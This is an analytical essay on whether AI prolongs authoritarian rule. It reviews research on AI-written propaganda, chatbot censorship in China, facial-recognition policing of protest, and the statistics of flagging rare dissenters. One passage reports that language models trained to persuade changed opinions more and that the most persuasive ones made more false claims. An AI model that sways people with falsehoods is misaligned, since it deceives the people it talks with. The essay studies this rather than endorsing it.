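In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written propaganda on 8,221 Americans. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write new articles on the same themes. Among people who read no article on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original article and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved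 the instructions or threw out the worst results, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals.

A real campaign produced similar evidence. In *Generative Propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with Russian links that began using a language model in September 2023. The model increased the site's output, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

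Conversations seem to persuade people more than articles do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions considerably more than a fixed message written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and their claims were more often false.

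A government assistant that millions of people consult about pensions and permits would let rulers hold this kind of conversation with them. But the British participants were paid to take part, and no one contradicted the model during the conversation. Goldstein's readers did not know that a foreign state was behind the articles, whereas Chinese or Russian citizens usually know that the state runs their television. The results show that AI can change opinions on issues people have not thought much about, but they are weaker evidence that it can make someone with unpaid wages admire the government.

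Spreading the material still takes staff too. In February 2026, OpenAI blocked a user in China who had tried to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the case exposed a network with hundreds of employees and thousands of automated accounts.

### Censorship inside language models

Chinese censors long relied on lists of banned words, backed by thousands of human moderators. Users got around the lists with puns, writing "river crab" (*héxiè*) for "harmonisation" (*héxié*), the official euphemism for censorship. The Insider reports that newer models can recognise these puns and read text in distorted images, so companies need people mainly to train the systems and decide the hardest cases.

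Chatbots also give censored answers. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The second requirement suggests that the authorities want chatbots to give approved answers rather than just refuse.

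In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and contained more factual errors. The differences between Chinese and foreign models were larger than those between questions asked in Chinese and in English. This suggests that the companies deliberately restricted their models, since bias simply absorbed from Chinese text should appear mainly in Chinese.

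Propaganda can enter foreign models as well. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state-scripted news in open training data. When they trained an open model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

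Both studies measured what models write but did not test how it affects readers' beliefs. In an older experiment, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools to bypass China's internet filters. Nearly half never used them, and access alone had no detectable effect on what students knew or believed. Students who also received rewards for reading foreign news kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. This suggests that a chatbot's default answer could matter, because people who seldom look for uncensored news may also seldom check what a chatbot tells them.

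Censorship can backfire, too. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that people who repeatedly encounter automated censorship may lose trust in the institutions behind it. Deleting a post can also signal that something important has happened.

### From opinions to survival

None of these experiments measured whether a regime lasted longer. The closest evidence is about votes. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov et al., 2011) compared parts of Russia that could and could not receive NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, before the 1999 parliamentary election. Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. A swing that large could decide a close election, though Russia then had far more open competition than most autocracies allow.

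Propaganda may also protect a regime without making people like it more. Haifeng Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew the official political curriculum best were no more satisfied with the government than others, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to join in dissent. In the defection inequality, propaganda can raise *p*, people's estimate of the regime's chance of survival, even when nobody believes its content. An experiment that measures only whether readers agree with an article would miss this effect.

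Better services and better propaganda can prolong a regime only modestly. Elections and popular uprisings account for 43 percent of regime endings, or about 2.15 percentage points of a 5 percent yearly risk. If the two improvements together cut the risk from elections and uprisings by a fifth, the regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to just under 22. Neither would do much to prevent coups, because the generals and ministers who could stage one belong to the informed elite that Guriev and Treisman describe and already know how well the ruler governs.

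## Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

Police facial recognition probably reduces local unrest in China, while cameras without it seem to have little effect beyond the street where they are installed. Nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of studies of China. It concerns disputes in particular cities, which seldom threaten the regime, so it is only indirect evidence about how long autocracies last.

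### Police buy surveillance where they expect trouble

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading because governments tend to spend more on coercion when they are threatened. Facial recognition could therefore appear to have no effect on protest, or even to increase it, when it actually reduces it.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, partly got around this. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events automatically from news reports. Only about a quarter of these were protests such as demonstrations. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. They combined this record with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those that went to any of 7,837 firms working on facial recognition. In one of these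 contracts, from August 2018, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after a police force bought AI, it was hiring fewer people, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A force that bought the software for show would have had little reason to reorganise its staff.

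Because unrest leads to purchases of police AI, Beraja and colleagues needed a cause of unrest that had nothing to do with the police. They used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather. If the technology works, a city that already has a large stock of police AI should have less unrest than a city with less police AI and weather equally favourable to unrest.

To avoid cherry-picking, Beraja and colleagues selected from 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, using LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, but it did much better when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because weather matters little when nobody has a reason to gather.

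### A quarter less response to the weather

Leaving out the adjustments for each prefecture and each quarter, the main result is

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.01 × *A* − 0.23 × *W* × *A*

*W* is how far the weather favours unrest, and *A* is the stock of AI that the local police had bought by the previous quarter. Both, like unrest, are measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI (*A* = 0), weather that is one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI (*A* = 1), it raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23, or 0.69. The extra AI therefore reduces the weather's effect by 25%.

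Beraja and colleagues ran the same calculation with other things in place of police AI, to see whether something else about these cities could explain the result:

| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of favourable weather | Change with one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | −0.23 | 25% |
| Police AI and cameras together | 0.91 | −0.57 | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 5% (could be chance) |
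| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 1% (could be chance) |

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no detectable effect on protest. That counts against the idea that places that adopt new technology have fewer protests simply because they are better run. Cameras alone also had no detectable effect, but they seemed to make facial recognition more effective, as one would expect if police need both footage and software to search it.

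The comparison with other public bodies doesn't clearly show that police AI has a larger effect than hospital AI. The police estimate is five times as large, which suggests a difference, but the gap between the two estimates is 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.23 if they are treated as independent.

### Weak points in the estimate

In the version above, the estimate for police AI is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. If AI had no effect, between 5 and 10 percent of such samples would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero by chance. Given the standard error, the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for population, local income and government revenue together, the estimate grew slightly and became significant at the 5 percent level.

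Unlike the weather, the amount of AI the police have is within their control, so a prefecture with a lot of it may also have stricter officials or better informers, and either could keep people at home on a day that favours protest. The study tests several such explanations, though no set of checks can cover them all. Protest did not respond differently to the weather in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion, and so more reason to keep order. Allowing for police hiring left the result nearly unchanged.

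The headline figure also describes how unrest responds to a shock, though readers can easily mistake it for a fall in total unrest. In average weather, where *W* is zero, only the −0.01 term remains. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter and the standard deviation was 18.5, so the unrounded coefficient of −0.008 means about 0.15 fewer events a quarter, or 6 percent. With all the controls, the coefficient shrinks to −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. These small figures may understate AI's effect, because they are still subject to the original problem that police buy more AI where unrest is common. Even so, the study does not establish that a city with more facial recognition has a quarter less unrest over a year. In *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, an article from MIT's news office, Dizikes (2023) likewise notes that the researchers could not estimate that effect directly.

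A standard deviation nearly eight times the average also means that a few prefectures had many events while most had hardly any. The busiest places probably strongly influence the estimates, and the same software may make no difference in a small town that buys it.

News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. If cities that buy surveillance also suppress more reporting, unrest would seem to fall even if only the reporting did. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that their counts resemble those of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. They also find similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. These are reasonable answers, though reporting on all three kinds of event could have the same gap.

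Contracts are also an imperfect measure of AI. The study counts them, so a small upgrade can weigh as much as a citywide system. Its list of firms includes Hikvision, which makes cameras as well as software.

Another weakness affects only the finding that unrest leads police to buy AI. To check their estimate of 0.20, Beraja and colleagues re-estimated it using only unrest predicted by the weather, and got 0.38. Their method splits the data into random groups, so the result depends on the seed, the number that starts the randomization. Across 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.24. Police still seem to buy AI in response to unrest, but the size of the effect is probably closer to 0.20 or 0.24 than to 0.38.

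### What the contracts do for the firms

*AI-tocracy* also examines whether repression helps the AI industry. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first police contract from a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten (48.6 percent) more software products than they otherwise would have. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and they gained more than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest.

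A police contract brings a firm money and can give it access to large collections of face images, which it can use to train products for shops and banks. Firms with these contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few firms export.

The title refers to a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI suppresses more unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested the purchases, the effect on firms and the effect on unrest separately. They did not test whether the additional software made the police better at preventing protest. The number of software registrations is a poor measure of quality, and the researchers acknowledge that most of these products are small improvements. The loop is plausible, and each link has some support, but nobody has measured how fast it operates or whether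 it slows down.

### Cameras without recognition

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about cameras using a different method. It used image-recognition software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs taken at 577,637 places in China, then compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests, about fifteen times as many as in *AI-tocracy*.

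Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. The most heavily watched blocks had fewer protests, but only within 200 metres of the cameras. There were signs of slightly more protest than usual between 200 and 400 metres away, and no effect beyond that.

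A visible camera seems to make protesters move a short distance away. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about an eighth of a square kilometre, so covering a built-up area of 100 square kilometres would take about 800 such circles, even if they fitted together without overlapping. A government could install that many cameras, but the effect would depend on protesters having nowhere else nearby to stand.

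The paper attributes the difference to what each technology allows the police to do. A camera can make people behave cautiously while they are in front of it. Facial recognition lets police get a name and address from the footage, so they can go to an organiser's home before a gathering grows, even if the organiser has moved to another street to avoid the camera.

The agreement between the two studies adds some support to their finding because they measure both protest and cameras differently. *AI-tocracy* counts the cameras that police bought, while the street-image study counts cameras visible from the street. Their measures of facial recognition are less independent, since both studies infer it from procurement records.

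The street-image study's result for facial recognition is also a correlation. Richer or better-run cities might both buy more software and have fewer protests. But police also buy these systems in response to unrest, which should make the correlation more positive. It is still negative, which is modest evidence that the technology reduces protest.

### The people in red armbands

Chinese cities still employ large numbers of people to watch their neighbours. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) describes agents in red armbands or vests whom she met during fieldwork in Shaanxi province. Some are "grid" workers, each responsible for a small block of households. Others keep track of migrants or visit people the authorities consider a threat, including past protesters.

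These agents are not formal civil servants, and their pay depends on a monthly score. Many neighbourhoods start them on ten points. An agent loses one point for failing to visit people on the watch list or to record patrols, and two to five points for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

Guo finds that human and digital surveillance are both associated with fewer protests. Citizens' complaints are also less likely to escalate into unrest where there are more human agents, but not where there are more cameras. Agents know what people are angry about and, unlike cameras, can promise a worker that someone will look into his unpaid wages or warn him what will happen if he brings his colleagues to the town hall.

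Guo's result on cameras and the number of protests seems to conflict with the other two studies, which find no citywide effect. The studies may be measuring different things, since a count of cameras includes those with and without recognition software. It is also hard to be sure that the agents cause the calm, because governments decide where to send them, and an agent who loses half his score when a dispute escalates has a strong incentive to report it as settled.

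Even so, the finding suggests that AI surveillance cannot fully replace human agents. Most unrest begins with a grievance, and software that identifies the aggrieved does not resolve it. In her dissertation, Guo argues that this is why local governments keep paying people for the work when cheaper digital methods are available. AI may still make these agents more useful by checking that they do their rounds. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, reports that cities that track their agents digitally have had fewer protests.

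A conversational system could, in principle, also take over some of the listening and reassuring, but none of these studies tested one. The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before language models could read or answer complaints on a large scale, so its results are about a narrow, older kind of AI.

### Compliance that wears off

Surveillance might have less effect as people get used to it. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compares how people in China behaved soon after new surveillance systems arrived and later on, using two pilot projects that happened to coincide with two national social surveys.

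Compliance with the authorities rose markedly when surveillance was new, then declined, and strengthening the surveillance did not bring back the initial rise. Chen and Zhan argue that people at first overestimate the risk of getting caught, and watch themselves and one another. Over time they see what happens to those who break the rules, and adjust.

Compliance here means routine obedience, and protest may follow a different pattern. People who ignore a minor rule without consequence learn that monitoring is lax, but they would learn the opposite if they organised a march and police came to their door the next morning. If facial recognition works mainly by helping police find particular people, as the street-image study argues, its effect need not fade in the same way. That would depend on whether officers keep acting on what the software flags, including false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian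 AI* argues that every such system must trade off false alarms against missed threats.

The finding weakens estimates based on the period just after a purchase. This is less of a problem for *AI-tocracy*, which measures the stock of AI that police had built up over time, but Chinese police bought most of that stock within a few years. A study of the same cities over two decades might find a smaller effect.

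Most people in China seem to accept surveillance rather than resent it. Guo showed some survey respondents official messages in favour of government surveillance, then asked all respondents whether they supported more of it. A message about protecting children and the elderly raised support by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. About 46 percent of respondents had no interest in petitions, protests or similar activities, and many did not think the authorities would target them. The survey had too few people from regions such as Xinjiang, where surveillance is harshest, to measure opinion there, which might be very different.

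Acceptance may also depend on what people believe surveillance is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study how reactions to surveillance vary with how intrusive it is and how aware people are that the state intends it as a means of control. If that awareness creates problems for the government, it makes sense that officials emphasize helping lost children and elderly people who have fallen in the street.

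### Arrests after the rally

Russia shows most clearly how police use AI surveillance against protesters. On 21 April 2021, people gathered in Moscow to support the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The police, who had arrested thousands at rallies that winter, mostly left them alone at the protest but began going to their homes over the following days.

*How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, describes how police woke a student, Artem Pugachev, in his dormitory four days after a protest. In court he watched footage from an ordinary city camera that showed people walking past and froze when he turned his face to the lens. The judge gave him ten days in detention. In 2021, OVD-Info counted 454 detentions made after protests rather than during them, 363 of them related to a rally in April. In 2018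 it had counted 219 nationwide, usually of one or two people at a time.

Police rarely admitted in writing how they had found people. OVD-Info inferred this from court files that showed a street image beside a passport photograph, sometimes with a similarity score. In two cases the score was about 78 percent, and one of those men had been wearing a medical mask.

About 6,000 people took part in Moscow by the official count, which is probably too low. Even if all 363 detentions were of Moscow protesters, only about 6 percent of the crowd would have been detained. For most people, the technology raised the risk of detention slightly, and the risk remained small. But the arrests did not produce pictures of police beating a crowd, which can bring more people onto the streets, and participants who got home safely could not rule out being arrested later.

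Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes a review of more than 2,000 court cases, which found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also used facial recognition to detain people before they could protest. OVD-Info has since counted at least 595 uses of the technology against dissenters, of which 141 were preventive detentions.

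These records show how police used the cameras, but they cannot show how much protest the cameras prevented, because the government was making protest more dangerous in other ways at the same time. In March 2022 it introduced long prison terms for spreading "false information" about the army, and it had already banned Navalny's organisations. Moscow might have had nearly as little protest without facial recognition. The Russian cases add to the Chinese statistics by showing how police went from an image of a face to a visit to that person's home.

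### From local unrest to the end of a regime

The Chinese studies count protest events, but a regime has more reason to worry about the size and demands of protests. Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) report in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* that protesters under surveillance have adapted by concealing their identities and splitting into smaller groups. If a march of 5,000 people became fifty gatherings of 100, the count would rise from one event to fifty with no change in the number of protesters. A regime would probably still prefer the small gatherings because they are easier to ignore.

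Police AI reduces the response of local unrest to the weather by a quarter. It would be generous to assume that it also reduces the risk of a popular uprising by a quarter. Even if it did, uprisings account for about 0.85 percentage points of a 5 percent yearly risk of a regime ending, so the total risk would fall to about 4.8 percent. The regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to just under 21. With the larger reduction for AI and cameras together, expected life would rise to a little over 22 years.

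The true effect could be bigger. Police who can detain the first few organisers may prevent the kind of protest that sets off a wave of defections. An average over thousands of small disputes would not capture the effect of stopping the one protest that would have spread.

AI surveillance could also have a smaller effect on protests large enough to threaten a regime. The police can't arrest such a crowd person by person, and being recognised matters less to someone who expects the government to be gone in a week. Facial recognition may therefore work best against protests that the regime could have survived anyway. No country in these studies had an uprising that came close to succeeding, so the studies provide no evidence either way. Beraja and colleagues say their results should not be read as showing that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

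A fall in protest does not show whether people are less angry, because officials might also be making more arrests or spending money differently. Xu (2020) examines how digital surveillance changes what governments do. Local unrest is also useful to an autocrat, because the central government can learn from it which officials are stealing land or failing to pay wages. A mayor with good facial recognition can keep such disputes off the streets, so the leadership may learn about them later or not at all.

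## Can AI find real opponents and tell rulers the truth?

AI is much better at following people whom the police already suspect than at finding unknown opponents in a whole population. Rulers can also use it to learn much about what people do, but less about the opinions people are afraid to express. They need to know those opinions even more when surveillance prevents the protests that could reveal them.

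### What fear hides

A dictator can't tell whether people admire him or only pretend to, as the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him all their prizes for it, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe concludes that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

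The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu made a similar mistake in late 1989, when he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He seems to have expected applause, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains that such collapses surprise almost everyone because people hide their discontent (preference falsification) until a minor event brings it into the open.

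*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that Wintrobe's conclusion does not always hold. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes it easier for a ruler to call out his security forces before a revolt begins. In the model, an opposition can overthrow the ruler only if he is unpopular and has not called out his forces. Neither side knows how popular he is, but both hear what people say in public. The more repressive the regime, the more likely people are to praise a ruler they dislike.

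Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler is 40 percent likely to be popular, and that the opposition will challenge him if it thinks he is more than 30 percent likely to be unpopular.

| Chance that people praise an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler who hears praise is popular | Opposition's choice if he does not call out his forces |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | Waits |
| 50% | 57% | Challenges him |
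| 90% | 43% | Challenges him |

When repression is mild, people believe the praise and the ruler is safe. When repression is at 50 percent, he can pay to call out his forces, which is unnecessary 57 percent of the time, or do nothing and lose power 43 percent of the time. At 90 percent, praise means little, but a state that repressive can usually call out its forces so cheaply that the ruler always does, and he stays in power without learning whether he needed them.

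A partly free election can help the ruler in the middle case. If he limits the rigging so that a victory remains convincing, his chance of surviving without calling out his forces rises from 57 to 82 percent, because the opposition also sees the result. He could learn from a confidential AI estimate of his popularity when he needs his forces, but the estimate would not persuade his opponents that he is popular.

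### Ten threats among a million people

A ruler who cannot learn what everyone thinks might still try to find the few people who would act against him. Software that looks for them gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the police investigate. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags many innocent people, which creates grievances and overloads the police, while a high one misses real opponents.

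The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it is right about 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it will probably catch all ten. But it will also flag 1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

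The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of threats flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)

Here the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a threat by 99, but those odds started at about 1 to 100,000.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure for such systems, because a program that never flagged anyone would still classify 99.999 percent of these people correctly. A buyer needs to know how many threats a system misses and how many innocent people it flags, and vendors have little reason to volunteer either figure.

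### Repeated checks

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve this problem: "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." This is too strong, because the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which a government can lower by checking the flagged people again. If each check is 99 percent accurate and the checks' errors are independent, the false alarms almost disappear.

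| Checks | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Two | 100 | 9.8 |
| Three | 1 | 9.7 |

Until recently, the time needed to read so many files was a serious obstacle. An officer spending an hour on each of 10,000 files would need more than five years of full-time work. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves note that human review takes away the speed that made AI attractive. A language model can read the same files in hours. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models, which can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, may make it cheaper to identify dissenters.

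*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports. In these systems, AI flags suspicious users or internet traffic, then human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

The table's weakness is that it assumes independent errors. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent people look suspicious in their records, perhaps because they share a flat with a dissident or often travel to the capital. If each further check wrongly flags 90 percent of these people and 1 percent of the rest, about 1,880 innocent people remain flagged after two checks and 1,620 after three. In a country of 1.4 billion, three checks would leave about 2.3 million innocent people flagged, compared with about 1,400 if the errors were independent.

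Running the same model three times on the same phone records would therefore achieve little. Different models might also make the same mistakes if they use the same records. A useful second check needs new evidence, such as bank transfers, an informer's report or an interview. Gathering it takes more work and may alert the suspect.

A regime can still limit the damage by matching its response to its certainty. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads a program to open another file, but much more if it leads the police to raid a home. The police can set a low threshold of suspicion for opening a file and a high one for a raid, though they will still make mistakes.

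People also change their behaviour when they know what the software looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Once the police rely on keywords, movements or social ties, opponents use coded language and leave their phones at home. But an organiser without a phone reaches fewer people, so a system that opponents can evade may still weaken them.

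According to Kuran's theory, most of the people who bring down a government in a sudden uprising join only once others have. More checks cannot help the software identify them beforehand, because they have no plans yet for it to discover, and many could not say what they would do.

### Following people the police already know

The same test works far better on a group in which threats are common:

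| People tested | Threats in the group | Flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| A more rebellious population | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Contacts of known activists | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| People with a record of organising protests | 1 in 10 | 92% |

The figures for contacts and past organisers are invented, but police forces everywhere start with a list of such people. AI can help them keep track of everyone on it and extend it to friends and colleagues. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but they consider this a different kind of task from judging people the police know nothing about.

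One reason is that officers can check an identification more easily than a prediction. In Moscow, they could compare street footage with a passport photograph. But if they detain someone because software predicts he will organise a protest, nobody finds out whether he would have done so. Software that predicts dissent therefore gets little feedback on its mistakes.

A regime that concentrates on known suspects will miss people with no record. It can tolerate this risk if new leaders need months to build a following, because it will probably notice them in that time. The risk is greater when a protest spreads in a few days and has no obvious leaders.

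### Health codes and blank paper

China's health codes show how easily officials can control people they have already identified, and how the public may react. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. The system gave some people red codes by mistake, and they got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

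In 2022, depositors at rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their savings after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. That July, a protest over the frozen accounts ended in violence. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop, and the software worked as they intended, so the episode was not a statistical error, though Anastasopoulos and Lian treat it as a failure of the system. The damage came from publicity, because people across the country used the same app and could see that officials might do the same to them.

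In October 2022, a protester on Beijing's Sitong Bridge hung banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". The next month, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and some made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the "White Paper" protests their name. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

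Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The term exaggerates the role of software. People were angry about long lockdowns, which would have been hard to bear even if every code had been correct, and the restrictions were also straining the economy. Still, the protests are evidence that a system designed to identify individuals can fail to stop a large group with the same grievance. The regime could survive the protests anyway, because it could drop the policy and pursue participants afterwards.

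### Training data without dissent

Repression can also spoil the data an AI system learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or disguise what they mean, so software trained on their posts has few examples of open dissent to learn from. This leaves it poorly equipped to recognize dissent in a crisis, when people suddenly speak more freely.

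Yang tested this on Chinese censorship, using 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and a Chinese social media company's own model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but accuracy improved significantly with posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China does not censor.

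Law, by contrast, writes that studies have found foreign data does not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts can be true if Twitter posts improve a system but still leave it worse than one trained on free speech at home. Chinese Weibo users have their own slang, much of which never appears abroad.

Newer language models should reduce the problem further, though probably not remove it. They learn from text from around the world, so they can recognize criticism of a government before a censor gives them any local examples. But Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve it.

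A case from September 2025 suggests that censors can react quickly to a new subject. A live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that one user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", but the message never arrived. Chinese social networks also suppressed the subject after an initial surge of posts. But this may show only that someone added a few words to a list. The blank sheets of 2022 were harder to censor because they contained no words.

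Censorship inside a model can also make it less useful to the state. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*), Jennifer Pan recalled asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When its answer reached Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared. Her colleague Molly Roberts pointed out that an AI that handles politics badly would also be bad at censoring political content. A security agency could use a version without the public version's outer filters, but removing them would not fix gaps in what the model learned.

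### Officials who tell the ruler what he wants to hear

Yang's experiment concerns citizens who hide their views, but officials distort information too. Local officials may suppress alerts or omit incidents from their reports when national leaders demand stability, and may exaggerate threats to look loyal and hard-working when leaders demand vigilance. An AI system trained on these reports repeats the distortion, and a precise risk score may look more trustworthy than the reports behind it.

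The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information in one place had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI could turn it into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI can make dictators' decisions worse. Suppose a leader believes that one region is disloyal and sends extra police there. The extra police record more offences, software trained on those records rates the region as more dangerous, and the leader sends still more police. In a democracy, journalists, courts or opposition politicians might expose the error, but an autocracy has fewer people who can safely do so.

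Farrell himself says the essay made plausible claims but did not prove them, and he regards Yang's study as better evidence. But Yang's study covers censorship and does not show that AI has made a ruler misjudge a war or a famine.

Such misjudgements may come less from the data than from the people around the ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. Better-informed officials cannot stop him. If the model is right, an accurate AI forecast would help only if he trusted it more than he trusted his officials and its developers dared to let it contradict him.

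### Information that officials do not control

A ruler could use AI to bypass his officials. Roberts told Truex that a government might no longer have to depend on people whose incentives differ from its own, because a machine could gather the information directly. For example, the central government could check a provincial governor's report on factory activity against satellite images, electricity use and card payments.

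AI in an autocracy can learn from electricity meters and payment systems, which record what people do, and not only from falsified reports. A month's spending is harder to fake than a cheer at a rally. A ruler who sees a sudden rush to withdraw savings can infer that people distrust the banks, even if nobody says so in public.

But officials can manipulate these measures once their careers depend on them. If rulers judge a governor by electricity use, he can order factories to leave their machines running. Faking dozens of measures at once would be harder, particularly if he did not know which ones mattered.

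People's behaviour also reveals only part of what they think. A worker who goes to his job every day may be content, frightened or waiting for a chance to strike, so rulers still need to give people ways to complain. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China lets the internet inform the central government while preventing people from using it to organise protests. AI makes such a policy easier to run, since software can read every complaint and count how many concern the same polluted river. Pan was less sure that governments would benefit, because AI also produces far more text to sort through.

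### Backlash

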